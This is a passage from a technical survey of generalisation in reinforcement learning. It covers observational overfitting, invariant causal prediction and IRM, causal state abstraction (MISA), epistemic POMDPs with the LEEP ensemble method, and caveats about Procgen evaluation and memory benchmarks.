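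The old decoder can work on the new images only if some assumption ties them to the old ones. A bounded C is one such assumption. Another is that the candidate decoders are so restricted that any two that agree on the old images also agree on the new ones. In the lock, for instance, a decoder that can read only the three state bits gives the same answer however the rest of the image changes. Restricting the decoders this way requires knowing beforehand which parts of the image carry the state. Data from several renderers can partly identify those parts if the features that are reliable across these renderers are also reliable under the next one.

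## Training on several renderings to find stable features

In this line of work, each environment is the same task with its own renderer. An agent that trains in several environments can check which visual features keep their meaning across their renderers, which it cannot do with only one. If red goes with open doors in one training environment and with closed doors in another, colour is a poor guide to a third, while the position of the handle may be a good one.

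### Playing by the scoreboard

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how easily an agent picks up the wrong features. They trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where reward comes from moving right, and drew saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence an agent's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. The game is deterministic, so the timer is a good clue to how far Sonic has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

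Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training modestly improved play on 11 unseen levels. Mean reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network called NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a residual network called IMPALA, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The maps also highlighted other misleading features, such as clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

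Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and model it by splitting the renderer in two:

q_θ(z) = h(f(z), g_θ(z)).

Here θ identifies the environment, f produces the features that look the same in every environment, g_θ produces those that vary, and h combines them into one observation. Both kinds of features depend on the latent state z. The ducks in the earlier park example move regardless of the agent and reveal nothing about its position, but the scoreboard does reveal something about it, so during training the agent can learn to rely on the scoreboard instead of the features that would have generalised.

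A small example shows why training on several renderings helps. Suppose the state is a number z, the best action is also z, and the agent observes the pair (z, θz). Its policy is a = k₁z + k₂θz. If the only training environment has θ = 1, any weights with k₁ + k₂ = 1 give the best action. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights at the same rate and stops when both equal ½. In a test environment with θ = −1, the action is then ½z − ½z = 0 in every state. If the agent trains on both environments, the weights must also satisfy k₁ − k₂ = 1, so the only solution is k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.

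Larger problems need more environments. Song and colleagues used a linear quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and gave the agent 100 stable inputs and 1,000 varying ones, which each environment generated with its own random matrix. For each component of the action, the policy has 1,100 weights and each environment supplies 100 equations, so at least 11 environments are needed to determine the weights. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of varying inputs. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can. The extra layers changed which of the many perfect training solutions gradient descent found.

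Another experiment repeated the design on standard simulated control tasks, using ten training environments and PPO. Test performance improved noticeably during training on CartPole and Swimmer but not on some other tasks, even though the observations were constructed the same way. How much a misleading feature hurts performance therefore depends on the task's dynamics as well as on the observations.

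To test convolutional networks, Song and colleagues turned the state into an 84 × 84 image, with one half stable across environments and the other half varying. IMPALA-LARGE, a bigger version of IMPALA, generalised best and NatureCNN worst, the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. They then showed the networks only the varying half, so that the agent could succeed only by memorising each environment. When the underlying task was a linear quadratic regulator, NatureCNN could memorise 30 environments but not 50, and IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5. IMPALA-LARGE, which had generalised best, couldn't memorise even 2, although it had the most parameters.

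On CoinRun, with 100 training levels, every network design Song and colleagues tried scored 9 or 10 in training and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels. The gap has both visual and other causes because the layout also changes from level to level. The synthetic tasks isolate the visual cause, but their observations look nothing like a camera image, and the stable and varying parts are in fixed places. Song and colleagues point out that a designer who knew those places could solve the problem trivially by penalising the weights applied to the varying part. The harder task is to find the stable part without being told where it is.

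### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians had already worked on a version of that task. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that a causal relationship keeps working when other things change. Suppose there are data from several environments on a target Y and candidate predictors X₁, …, X_p. Invariant causal prediction looks for a set S of predictors for which one rule holds everywhere:

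Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε, summing over k in S.

The coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of the predictors in S. The predictors' distributions may change in any way. The direct causes of Y satisfy these conditions as long as no environment interferes with Y. The method tests every subset of the predictors, discards those inconsistent with the data, and returns only the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

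This makes the method conservative. If all the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset of variables passes, including the empty one, so the passing subsets have no variable in common and the method returns none. The method needs to be given which environment each data point came from, but not what differed between the environments.

Pixels are a poor fit for this procedure because a single pixel is seldom a meaningful cause. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the features as well. Their leading example has a cause X₁ with variance σ², a target Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. With σ² = 10, the best linear prediction of Y is about 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.91. Using X₁ alone gives an error of 10. An ordinary learner therefore puts most of the weight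 on X₂, however much data it has. If a test environment sets X₂ to a million, its prediction is wrong by about 910,000, while predicting Y from X₁ alone gives the same error as before.

The clue is that the coefficients move. With σ² = 20, the best weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, whereas the best weight on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one final predictor is optimal in every training environment at once. Its practical version, IRMv1, trains a network Φ that outputs the prediction directly, and minimises

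Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The gradient shows whether slightly changing w, a number that multiplies every prediction, would reduce that error. A predictor that uses only X₂ needs a coefficient of 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, so any single coefficient leaves a penalty in at least one of them. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for stability.

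The penalty can detect a misleading feature only if its relationship with the target varies during training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, treats this variation as a precondition of IRM, so it deliberately varies the strength of the shortcuts between training sets. Even with variation, IRMv1 sometimes fails. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variants of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour gives a clue to the label. The failures were clearest where colour was the stable feature and the digit's shape was not.

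### Keeping every cause of the return

Zhang and colleagues brought these ideas to block MDPs. Their relaxed block MDP adds to the plain one a noise variable η with dynamics of its own, which may differ between environments. If the image x shows the pair (z, η), then

P(x′ | x, a) = p(z′ | z, a) · pₑ(η′ | z, η).

The subscript e appears only on the noise, so all environments share the same latent dynamics. The noise may respond to the latent state but can't influence it or the reward. This setting differs from the exogenous block MDP, where the agent has no effect on the background. The clouds in Sonic fit the relaxed version because they move when Sonic does.

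In their theory, Zhang and colleagues assume that the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the latent state, and ask which ones to keep. They also assume that variables at one step affect only the next step and the current reward, and that the components of the next observation are independent given the current observation. Each environment alters one variable, which must not be a direct or indirect cause of the reward.

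The agent needs to keep more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Zhang and colleagues remark that the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires both velocities. Two upright poles earn the same reward now, but if one is swinging fast, it will soon fall.

Their Theorem 1 therefore keeps all the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning the variables that affect it directly, the variables that affect those, and so on. The resulting representation is a bisimulation in every environment of the family. The reward depends only on variables in this set, so two observations that have the same values for these variables earn the same reward. The set also contains every cause of its own members, so their next values depend only on their current values and the action. The environments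 differ only in what lies outside the set, so both statements hold in all of them.

When the variables are already given, a search can find this set. The linear algorithm, a form of what Zhang and colleagues call MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction), stores transitions together with a label for their environment. It applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each variable that this turns up, and continues until nothing new appears. In a linearised CartPole, it would go from the reward to position and angle, and from those to the velocities. (The published pseudocode adds variables to the finished set before examining their causes, so a literal implementation would stop after one round. The accompanying text describes the full search.)

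The search is exact, to a chosen level of confidence, if the relationships are linear and the training environments vary enough. However, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and even a tiny image has thousands of pixels.

### Separating scene from state in a neural network

For images, Zhang and colleagues replace the search with a neural network that splits what it sees. A shared encoder φ should capture the task-relevant state. A second encoder ψ, separate for each environment, captures everything else. One model, f_s, predicts the next output of φ, and another, f_η, predicts the next output of ψ. A generator D combines the two predictions into the next image. Training minimises

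J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ(x))),

where

J_D = Σₑ E[(D(f_s(a, φ(x)), f_η(a, ψ(x))) − x′)²]

J_R = Σₑ E[(r̂(φ(x), a, φ(x′)) − r)²].

J_D is the error in the predicted image. It ensures that φ and ψ together keep the information needed to generate the next frame. J_R is the error of a reward model r̂ that receives only the output of φ, so information about the reward has to pass through the shared encoder. The constants α_R and α_C weight the terms.

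Neither of these errors would stop φ from copying the whole image, including the background. The last term is meant to prevent this. A classifier C predicts from φ(x) which environment the image came from, and H is the entropy of that prediction, which is highest when C assigns every environment the same probability. C is trained to predict accurately, while φ is trained to raise this entropy. If one environment has a red background and the other a blue one, φ does best on this term by discarding the colour, which ψ can supply to the generator.

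The classifier term makes the distribution of features alike across environments, whereas IRM makes the best prediction from those features alike. Arjovsky and colleagues warned against matching distributions because the distribution of a true cause can also change between environments. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour can cause this change. If an agent falls over more often in front of a confusing background, then whether it has fallen helps identify the environment, and the classifier term pushes the encoder to hide this information even though the reward depends on it.

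### From three variables to a swinging pole

The four experiments of Zhang and colleagues cover different parts of this argument. The simplest uses three variables. In the version published at the ICML conference, they evolve as

x₁′ = x₁ + ε₁, x₂′ = x₁ + ε₂, x₃′ = x₂ + ε₃.

Zhang and colleagues trained on three environments with different noise and tested on environments that forced x₃ to new values. The linear algorithm kept x₁ and x₂ and dropped x₃. A predictor using only x₁ and x₂ had no generalisation error, while a least-squares predictor using all three variables did badly.

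Suppose least squares predicts the next x₂ as x₁ + 0.01x₃, where the correct weight on x₃ is zero and the small error comes from limited data. If x₃ stays near 1 in training, it shifts predictions by about 0.01 and adds about 0.0001 to the squared error, which is too little to notice. If a test environment sets x₃ to 10,000, the shift is 100 and the added squared error is 10,000. At x₃ = 1,000,000, the added squared error is 100 million. A smaller weight would need a larger x₃ to cause the same error, but for any nonzero weight w, the size of w·x₃ grows without limit as x₃ grows.

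The toy system shows the value of removing a variable completely, but it is an easy case because unlimited training data would drive the least-squares weight on x₃ to zero. Given x₁ and x₂, x₃ adds no information about the next step. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the misleading weight stays at 0.91 however much data there is.

The second experiment used images of Cheetah Run, a DeepMind Control suite task in which a simulated two-legged cheetah learns to run. The two training environments had different random background colours, and evaluation used two further colours. Over ten runs, MISA's model had lower prediction error on the new backgrounds than a model trained on the pooled data or MISA trained on a single background. IRM began with a much higher error, which fell very slowly. The experiment tests a real visual shift in pixels, but it measures only prediction, and Zhang and colleagues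 did not test whether an agent would run better with the model.

The third experiment varied the camera angle. The learner had to predict, from images, the actions of an expert that could read the cheetah's joint positions and velocities directly. It trained on two angles and was tested on a third. MISA's test error rose during training, but more slowly than that of the single-environment and pooled baselines. After heavy tuning, IRM did better than MISA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IRM benefited from the fixed dataset, because an agent that learns by acting keeps changing the distribution of its own data. The experiment also doesn't measure how errors accumulate once the learner is in control, because the learner only predicts the expert's actions one frame at a time.

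Only the last experiment trained an agent by reinforcement learning from start to finish, and it used no images. In CartPole Swing-up, the agent must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Zhang and colleagues gave SAC the physical state as a short list of numbers, plus an extra number that was a multiple of the last entry. The multiplier was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test. They also added Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.01), to the true state, which encouraged the agent to rely on the noise-free copy rather than the original entry. This setup is in effect Song and colleagues' g_θ with a single varying feature.

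MISA had a much smaller generalisation gap than SAC trained on both environments together or SAC with an IRM penalty on its critic. Ordinary SAC failed to generalise even without the noise. The task also allowed a shortcut, because the observation included a label for the environment. A flexible network could do perfectly in training by learning to halve the copy whenever the second label appeared, without learning anything about a multiple of 3.

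The comparison with IRM also depends on tuning. Arjovsky and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1,000 on coloured digits. On Swing-up, Zhang and colleagues found that SAC with the penalty learned nothing, even in the training environments, until they lowered the weight to 0.01. IRM is hard to use if the weight must be 100,000 times smaller on a new task, and its poor result may partly reflect the difficulty of finding the right weight.

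The experiments support the idea that differences between environments help a learner discard misleading inputs. None of them tested whether a MISA agent trained on pixels earns more reward under a new renderer.

### When the training environments are too few or too alike

With a single environment, no method of this kind can work from the data alone. In the two-number example, the agent that trained only at θ = 1 could not tell that half of its solution was fragile. More environments don't help if the misleading feature is the same in all of them. A robot that trains in twenty kitchens with white ceilings, for example, has no evidence about whether ceiling colour matters. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a variable that has the same value in every training environment. Adding it to the correct set of variables gives a larger set that also passes every check during training, but fails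 once a test environment changes the added variable.

Too little overlap is also a problem, because renderers with no images in common, as with the red and orange doors, can make the task arbitrarily hard. Zhang and colleagues' theory covers environments that share most of their observation variables and differ in one. A new background colour is close to that case, but a new camera angle moves every pixel, which may help explain why the test error still grew in the imitation experiment.

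Their bound on model error makes the dependence explicit. If a model's error in training is at most δ, its error in a new environment is at most

δ + 2L·W.

Here L limits how sharply the dynamics can vary between nearby encoded states, and W is the distance between the distributions of encoded states in the two environments. W is small if the encoder handles a green background correctly, but if it turns green images into codes it never produced in training, W is large and the bound is useless. The bound therefore shows why a stable encoder is valuable, but not that training will find one. Zhang and colleagues say the bound's conditions are hard to guarantee in practice.

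A second result limits the error in an action's estimated long-run value by

(J_R^∞ + γL·J_D^∞) ÷ (1 − γ),

where J_R^∞ and J_D^∞ are the worst errors in reward and dynamics over all observations. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning to make these errors small depends on the total number of samples, not the number of environments. That is reasonable for familiar images. But "all observations" includes those of the test renderer, so the limit on PAC guarantees described in the previous section applies here too.

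*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound that does count environments. For training levels from the same distribution as the test levels,

gap ≤ √(2D² · I ÷ |L|),

where D is the width of the range of possible values, |L| is the number of training levels and I is the information that the actor's representation carries about which level it is in. The classifier term in MISA tries to reduce the same kind of information. If the representation identifies the level perfectly, I is ln|L|, which gives a bound of 0.83D for two levels and 0.23D for 200. With two levels, then, the guarantee says little unless the encoder removes nearly all trace of the level. It says nothing about the Swing-up test, whose multiple of 3 lay outside the training range.

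### Invariance methods in 2025 and 2026

Simulators offer more direct evidence because they can render the same latent state in two ways. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) trains robot policies on such pairs. The encoder should give similar representations to two views of the same state with the same goal, even if the lighting or camera differs, and different representations to different states. Without the second requirement, the encoder could satisfy the first by giving every image the same representation.

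*Representation Convergence* (2025) argues that matched views are unavailable when a reinforcement learning agent has to generalise, because its environment keeps changing. It proposes mutual distillation, in which policies train together and learn to match each other's outputs. This is meant to discourage each policy from relying on irrelevant features, and the paper reports consistent gains in generalisation. The objection to matched views is stronger for a physical robot than for a simulator, where an experimenter can freeze the state and change the background.

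*The Right Future for Action*, a September 2026 study of models that predict the future to choose actions, re-rendered fixed simulator states with different textures or lighting to measure how much the models' representations changed. It also tested five kinds of image corruption. The study divided each change in representation by the average distance between different scenes, so a value of 1 would mean that a visual change moved the representation as far as a typical change of scene. The version built on V-JEPA2, a pretrained video model, moved least under all seven changes. Versions built on two other pretrained vision models, DINOv2 and VGGT, moved much further when the texture changed or the image was blurred. A small shift is encouraging but doesn't prove that the representation is good for control, because an encoder could recognise a room under any lighting and still miss the position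 of a cup in it.

Data augmentation creates extra renderings by altering the training images. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes implicit methods, which train on the altered images, from explicit ones, which add a penalty when the alteration changes the policy or value estimate. For an alteration T, the aim is π(a | x) = π(a | T(x)) for every image x and action a. Unlike invariant causal prediction, data augmentation requires the designer to decide in advance which differences are irrelevant. Changing colours at random would be a mistake if colour showed whether the door was open.

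How well such training generalises depends on what changes. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) trained robot policies on simulated demonstrations, randomising one factor at a time and testing on others. Policies trained with one kind of visual variation did reasonably well under another kind, but had limited success when the height of the table varied. A new table height changes the latent state and the movements the robot has to make, so a policy that completely ignored the height would fail.

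*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) examines which invariances an agent acquires without several labelled environments. It studies empowerment, an objective that favours influence over what happens next, and shows theoretically that the resulting representations can ignore features irrelevant to control while preserving the relevant ones, without rewards or expert data. The agent's actions play the part that different environments play in invariant causal prediction. However, a feature can affect reward even if the agent can't control it. The features selected under Theorem 1 would include a traffic light that the agent can't influence, because running a red light lowers the reward, whereas a representation learned only through empowerment might drop it.

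Surveys can make the case for causal invariance sound more settled than it is. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that features which give consistent value predictions across environments support policies that generalise robustly, because they capture causal structure. That follows if the training environments vary in the right ways, but the constant-variable example shows that consistency in training doesn't guarantee robust generalisation.

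The learning algorithm also affects which differences an encoder ignores. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compared DQN, which learns action values, with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Even when both agents solved the same task, DQN's representations became invariant to symmetries of the whole decision problem, such as a mirror image in which left and right swap roles, while PPO's became invariant to symmetries in the actions. Song and colleagues left open whether their findings about network size, which came from PPO and exact gradient descent, would hold for Q-learning. The difference between DQN and PPO is a reason not to assume they would.

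## How a fully observed task can become partly hidden at test time

The methods described so far try to produce an encoder that interprets new images correctly, but none can guarantee this from limited training. An agent therefore also needs a sensible way to act when its interpretation may be wrong. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that standard reinforcement learning doesn't provide one. They show that a task can behave like a POMDP at test time even if every image fully determines the state, because limited training leaves the agent uncertain what the images mean.

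### Two ways to find an otter

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Or it can look at a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live. The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed.

During training, the robot visits a fixed set of zoos and can learn to read all of their maps without error. Following the map then succeeds every time and peeking only 95% of the time, so an algorithm that maximises training reward chooses the map. But if the robot reads only 80% of unfamiliar maps correctly, it finds the otters in a new zoo 80% of the time, when peeking would have found them 95% of the time. This problem can't be detected from the training rewards, because peeking is the worse strategy in every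 training zoo. With enough training zoos, the robot would read more than 95% of new maps correctly, and following the map would again be the better strategy.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalise the robot's position as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Let M be a possible MDP, including its behaviour in situations the agent has never met, and let D be everything the agent experienced in training. The prior P(M) is the probability of each MDP before training, and conditioning on D gives the posterior P(M | D).

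Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing an M from the posterior and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent sees the image x but not M, so the full state is the pair (M, x). The transition probabilities are

p((M′, x′) | (M, x), a) = p_M(x′ | x, a) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise,

and the reward is R_M(x, a). The draw plays the same role as the coin that picks the renderer in the two-door example, except that it stands for the agent's ignorance and not for a random event in the world. A doctoral thesis that includes the same work, Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, makes clear that the agent still sees the whole image. What it can't see is how the environment will respond to that image.

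Proposition 5.1 connects this construction to test performance. If the true MDP is a draw from the prior P(M) and the training data D come from it, then every policy π satisfies

J_ep(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ],

where J_M(π) is the expected return of π in M and J_ep(π) is its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The proof is short. Given D, the true MDP has the distribution P(M | D), so the right-hand side is the average of J_M(π) over the posterior. An episode of the epistemic POMDP draws M from the same posterior and runs π in it, which gives the same average. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy, including policies with memory.

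The proposition holds only if the prior is right. If the zookeeper's prior implied that it could read 99% of new maps when the true figure was 80%, using the map would score higher in its epistemic POMDP, and it would do worse than by peeking. This condition is hard to meet for visual shifts. If the prior gives repainted kitchens zero probability, so does the posterior, whatever the training data. Even with the right prior, the policy is best only on average over the worlds that fit the data, so it may do badly in the one the agent faces.

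### Guessing the same label twenty times

To test whether ordinary algorithms run into this problem, Ghosh and colleagues turned FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories, into a reinforcement learning task. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and must name its category. After a wrong guess, it receives a penalty of 1 and sees the same picture again. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly, which carries no penalty, or after 20 guesses.

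Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When it mislabelled a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. DQN picks the answer with the highest estimated value. Its estimates depend only on the picture, which a wrong guess doesn't change, so it picks the same answer again. Training doesn't teach DQN to change its answer, because an agent that has learned every training label never needs a second guess. Poor exploration can't explain the result, since the researchers filled DQN's stored experience in advance with every possible answer to every training picture.

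Two variants of DQN matched it in training but did better on new pictures. One followed DQN for the first guess and then picked labels at random. The other used a classifier of the same design and always chose the most likely label it had not yet tried.

Suppose an agent's first guess is right for 80% of new pictures. If it keeps repeating a wrong guess, it makes 20 mistakes on each of the remaining pictures, which averages 0.2 × 20 = 4 mistakes over all pictures. If it instead tries the other nine labels in random order, it makes between 0 and 8 further mistakes, or 4 on average. Adding the first mistake gives 5 for each misread picture, which averages 0.2 × 5 = 1 over all pictures. Repeating wrong guesses therefore leads to four times as many mistakes, even though the first guesses are equally accurate. An agent that ignored the picture and guessed at random every time would average about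 7.9 mistakes, which is fewer than the repeating agent would make if its first-guess accuracy were below about 60%.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy with memory is to try the labels from most to least likely. Without memory, the best policy is random. If there is no limit on guesses and the agent names the correct label y with probability π(y | x) at each step, it makes 1/π(y | x) − 1 mistakes on average. Minimising the expected number of mistakes gives

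π(y | x) ∝ √p(y | x, D),

where p(y | x, D) is the probability that y is the right label, given the training data. In the made-up case, with the remaining 20% spread evenly over nine labels, this policy names its favourite only 40% of the time and each other label one time in fifteen. It makes 4 mistakes on average, compared with 1 for elimination. Repeating the first guess would have an infinite expected cost without the limit.

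In image classification, the most likely label is always the best answer because there is only one guess. A reinforcement learning agent may get several attempts and can often tell that an earlier one failed, so repeating the most likely guess may not be its best strategy.

### Where good policies and random policies both fail

Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal in nearly every plausible world may still be unsafe. Suppose that the action "switch" gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the worlds that fit the training data and −199 per step in the other 1%, while "stay" always gives 0. Always switching is optimal with probability 99%, but its expected reward is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random has an expected reward of −0.5 per step, and always staying has a reward of 0.

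The best action can even be one that is suboptimal in every world. A second construction has two equally likely worlds and two switches. In each world, one switch earns 1 and the other loses 2, but the switches swap roles between worlds. The optimal policy in either world always uses the switch that earns 1. A memoryless agent that doesn't know which world it is in loses 0.5 on average each time it uses a switch, so it does best by staying, just as the zookeeper may do best by peeking. As in the two-door example, an agent that remembers its rewards can do better, here by trying one switch to find out which earns 1.

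Many algorithms encourage policies to be somewhat random, but randomness helps an agent avoid repeating mistakes only where it is unsure. PPO, for example, usually includes a bonus for the entropy of the policy's choices. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a branching path of n left-or-right choices. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right end, and an agent that misses it starts again from the top. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first junction and then always turns the same way, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. A deterministic policy visits only one end, so it never finds a goal at the other. A policy that picks a side at random but also makes a random wrong turn 10% of the time at every later junction succeeds on at most ½ × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of its attempts, which is 19% for 10 junctions and 0.3% for 50.

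### LEEP

Computing the posterior over image-based environments is infeasible, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a small ensemble of policies. Their algorithm, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), first draws several random samples of the training levels, with replacement. A sample made of 200 draws from 200 levels contains about 127 different levels. Each sample serves as one guess about what the full family of levels is like, and LEEP trains a separate policy on each sample with PPO.

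The policies are linked through a combined policy that gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π̄(a | x) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | x) ÷ Σ_b max_j π_j(b | x).

If three policies are certain that the agent should go left and the fourth is certain that it should go right, their average goes left 75% of the time. The combined policy goes each way half the time, so a single dissenting policy is enough to keep an option open. Each member minimises

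L_PPO(πᵢ) + α E[ KL(πᵢ(· | x) ‖ π̄(· | x)) ],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the member's action probabilities are from the combined ones. If one policy has memorised a level that others have not seen, this penalty discourages it from choosing actions that none of them would choose. At test time the agent uses π̄.

The penalty is based on a lower bound on the combined policy's return in the sampled version of the epistemic POMDP. The bound is the members' average return minus a term that grows with their disagreement. To guarantee an optimal policy, α must be at least √2 · r_max ÷ ((1 − γ)² n), where r_max is the largest reward and n is the number of policies. For γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and n = 4, that is about 3,500. The experiments used α = 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version of LEEP that Ghosh and colleagues tested. They also acknowledge that four samples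 are a crude approximation of the posterior. Because the combined policy has no memory, it can't rule out actions that have already failed and can only make repeated failure less likely by choosing at random.

### LEEP on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They picked four games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, and used the easy mode with the usual 200 training levels. The agent sees 64 × 64 pixel images and chooses among 15 actions. Over five runs per game, LEEP achieved clearly higher test returns than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between runs. LEEP's generalisation gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

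Further comparisons on Maze and Heist tested which parts of the method mattered. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the ensemble alone explains only part of the gain. Linking the policies by their average also gave lower test returns than using their maximum. Distral, a similarly structured method designed to speed up learning on several tasks, learned the training levels faster but did not generalise better. These results support LEEP's design but, like the CoinRun scores of Song and colleagues, they don't separate the effects of visual changes from those of layout changes.

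LEEP's 2021 results improved on the PPO of that time but are not a current record. Researchers still use the same protocol, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), and continue to report gains from new methods. For example, *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant improvement from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state.

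Recent work also gives reasons to read older Procgen scores with care. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on eight of the games and compared its return on unseen levels with that of an agent that pressed buttons at random. Each trained policy played in two ways. "Sampled" play draws each action from the policy's probabilities, and "greedy" play always takes the most probable action. Four of the games show how much this choice can matter:

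| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same network scored five times as much as random play when it sampled its actions, but half as much when it always chose the most probable one. Keshari suggests that this greedy play may repeat a failing sequence of moves that random play would eventually escape. That would be the same mistake that DQN made with the clothes, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Keshari also tested whether duplicate buttons were to blame. Several of the 15 buttons have identical effects, so a policy that prefers to go left could split its probability among three "left" buttons and end up choosing something else. Greedy play still scored below random play in Miner and Heist when Keshari added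 up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. Sampling isn't always better, since it didn't beat greedy play in FruitBot.

The Heist result bears on LEEP. Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the average returns imply that sampled play completed about 29% of unseen levels and random play about 32%. In longer runs of 25 million steps, the return rose to 6.94 on training levels but was 3.00 on unseen levels, still no better than chance. Keshari's agents had a small training budget and are not among the best on Procgen, but Keshari notes that the Heist curve in the original Procgen paper also ends near 2 on unseen levels. If PPO does no better than chance on new Heist levels, beating PPO doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned to solve them.

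Most published code samples actions at test time. Keshari examined twelve Procgen codebases and found that eleven test on unseen levels. All eleven sample actions for their policy-gradient agents in those tests, nine of them without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Sampling measures the policy that the algorithm trained, so it is a reasonable default. But a stochastic policy that hedges, as LEEP's does, could score much worse if it always took its most likely action, so a reported gap needs to come with the rule used to choose actions.

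### Missing information and unread information

A new image may not show something the agent needs, like the cup behind the pillar. Or the agent may be unable to interpret the image, as with the zookeeper's unfamiliar map or a sliding puzzle with a new picture. The epistemic POMDP treats both as hidden variables, and memory can help with both. An agent can remember where the cup was before the pillar hid it, or that its first reading of the map led to the penguins. So if memory improves performance, we can't tell from that alone which problem the agent had.

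A better way to distinguish information the agent hasn't learned to use from information missing from the image is to ask how well a reactive agent would perform after unlimited training under the test conditions. If the image contains the information, the agent could learn to match one that is given the true state. If the information is missing, it would still perform worse. Extra training levels or renderings can therefore fix the first problem, while the second requires memory, more frames or another camera.

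The two problems also affect results differently. Missing information usually lowers performance in both training and testing, and may leave no generalisation gap. Information that is present but that the agent doesn't read can produce perfect training scores followed by a drop at test time. Both problems can occur together in practice. Ghosh and colleagues treat Procgen levels as fully observed contexts, whereas *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, by Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), classifies Procgen as partially observable even without considering that every episode brings a new level.

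### Testing whether memory helps

Researchers often test memory by hiding part of the state and comparing an agent that has memory with one that doesn't. This comparison can mislead because adding memory also changes the network. In simulated walking tasks with some measurements hidden, Tao and colleagues found that agents with recurrent networks, which carry a summary from one step to the next, often did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state. Recovering hidden information can't explain this advantage, because the memoryless agents already had all of it. Settings unrelated to memory also affected results. Wider networks improved results on a walking task that showed only velocities, and running more copies of the environment in parallel generally improved results in a maze, with the total amount of experience unchanged.

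Tao and colleagues therefore look for "memory improvable" tasks, in which an agent given more information about the state outperforms an agent given less when the algorithm, network size and other factors are roughly equal. The difference in performance measures how much an agent could gain by recovering the hidden information.

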